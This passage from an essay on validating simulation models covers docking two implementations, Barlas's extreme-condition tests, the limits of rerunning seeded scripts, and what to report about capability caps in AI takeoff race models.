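The two programs agreed in eleven of twelve comparisons. In the twelfth, on a 20 × 20 grid, Axelrod's program left 16.25 regions on average and Sugarscape left 9.23. The team traced the difference to a detail they had noticed but dismissed as small. Sugarscape let every agent act once, in random order, before any acted again, whereas Axelrod's program drew an agent at random each time, so some acted twice before others had acted once. When the team changed Sugarscape to match, the discrepancy disappeared.

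Docking also let them change Axelrod's rule that agents stay in place. With 100 stationary agents, about 20 cultures survived. When the agents could move and meet new neighbours, the average fell to 1.1. They concluded that lasting diversity in Axelrod's model requires completely different agents to have exactly zero chance of influencing each other. A takeoff result that requires exactly zero spillovers between laboratories is fragile in the same way.

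Axtell and colleagues distinguish three standards for saying that two models agree:

- Numerical identity means that they produce the same numbers.
- Distributional equivalence means that statistical tests can't tell their results apart.
- Relational equivalence means that they show the same pattern, such as an outcome that falls as the population grows.

A noiseless takeoff race should meet the first standard, apart from rounding and step errors. Noisy trials can meet only the second or third.

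The second standard is easier to meet with small samples, which make real differences hard to detect. A team that wants two programs to look equivalent therefore has an incentive to run them only a few times. In Langley's trials, the initial leader won 74% of the time at one noise level and 58% at a higher one. With 300 trials at each level, that difference is about four times its standard error. With ten at each, it would be smaller than its standard error, and the two versions would probably pass as equivalent.

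The exercise took about 60 hours of work, including a visit to settle questions that Axelrod's text had left open. That is little compared with the work wasted by building on a wrong result. The ambiguities were also useful findings, because each marked a choice that the description had left out.

### Extreme conditions

A model can reproduce the known data perfectly for the wrong reasons. In *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws*, Barlas demonstrated this by treating a detailed simulation of an invented epidemic as the real world and then building flawed models of it.

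In the invented world, people lose their immunity and can catch the disease again, which produces waves of infection about 32 months apart on top of a rising trend. One of the flawed models made immunity permanent. Barlas still obtained waves much like those in the invented world by raising the population growth rate and adjusting other values, and the model passed the usual comparisons with data.

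The flawed model failed as soon as he tested it outside normal conditions. When infected people never recovered, the number of visibly ill people in the invented world rose sharply and then declined, because the visibly ill had no children. The flawed model still produced waves. Halving fertility made the invented world's trend less steep, but it lengthened the model's waves from 35 months to 60. With no population growth, the model's waves disappeared even though the invented world's continued.

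*Model Validation in System Dynamics* (Barlas, 1994) describes two versions of the extreme-condition test. In the direct version, the modeller puts extreme values into a single equation and checks whether the result is plausible, without running the model. In the behavioural version, the modeller runs the whole model under extreme conditions. These conditions are useful because people often know what should happen in them. For example, a factory with no materials should produce nothing, but its output with 10% fewer materials may be hard to predict. Barlas advises testing a model's structure before measuring how well its output fits the data. In *Formal aspects of model validity and validation in system dynamics* (1996), he calls behaviour tests that reveal structural flaws the most promising direction for research on validation.

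The direct version of this test takes a few minutes on a takeoff model. In Langley's sharing rule, raising α to 100 gives a laboratory that is 10% more capable about 14,000 times as many resources as its rival. No chip supplier behaves like that, so the rule needs at least an upper limit on α. The bare law dS/dt = k · S^q has no term for computing power, so capability still becomes infinite when the supply of computing power is zero. Davidson and Houlden's equations pass that test, since research input falls to zero with computing power. They do less well at the opposite extreme, where unlimited AI researchers on today's chips make unlimited progress per day. The dispute over compute bottlenecks is largely about whether that result is absurd.

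### Why repetition is not enough

*Godlike Causal Eventuality* describes the route to a single dominant agent as "more robust than anyone had measured" and refers readers to ten simulation scripts. Publishing the scripts is good practice because anyone can rerun them, though a rerun is a weaker test than it may seem.

Programs generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If a second person runs the program with that seed and gets identical output, they have confirmed that the published results came from the published code. But the rerun repeats every assumption in the code, so it can't reveal errors those assumptions cause. In the two-agent race with a step of 0.1 and a cap of 10,000, the program gives a ratio of 1.7 every time, although the exact answer is 32.

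Running the model with new seeds also tests whether the result depended on lucky draws. Going from 300 trials to 30,000 cuts the sampling error by a factor of ten, but the estimate still converges on whatever the equations, the cap and the time step imply, which may be wrong. Only the random draws differ between trials, so the trials can reveal only the influence of those draws. Likewise, agreement among ten scripts that all contain the same growth law doesn't show what would happen under another law.

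All these checks can expose errors in the sense of Galán and colleagues, but not artefacts.

### What to report about a maximum

Axtell and colleagues ask authors for a precise account of how the model works and for the distribution of the results as well as the averages, because nobody can rebuild or compare a model without them. For a takeoff model with a maximum on capability, that account should include:

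- the value of the maximum, the scale it is on, and the reason for choosing it, including "to stop the numbers overflowing" if that was the reason;
- whether the run ends there, or the agents stay there, or they slow down as they approach;
- whether an agent at the maximum keeps its share of resources and can still block or help others;
- how many runs reached it, how capable the other agents were at that moment, and how much longer they would have needed;
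- the main results with a maximum 100 times lower and 100 times higher;
- the time step, the order of updating and the exact form of the noise, since each can change what happens near the maximum.

Modellers should test a limit on run length in the same way, because a program that always stops after 20 simulated years also leaves some races unfinished.

A paper can report all of this in a few sentences. For the two-agent race, it could write: "The program stops when an agent's capability reaches 10,000, a value we chose for convenience. At that point, the leader is 32 times as capable as the follower, which would reach the same level 0.093 time units later. If the program stops at 100 instead, the ratio is 2.1, and if it stops at one million, the ratio is 2,260."
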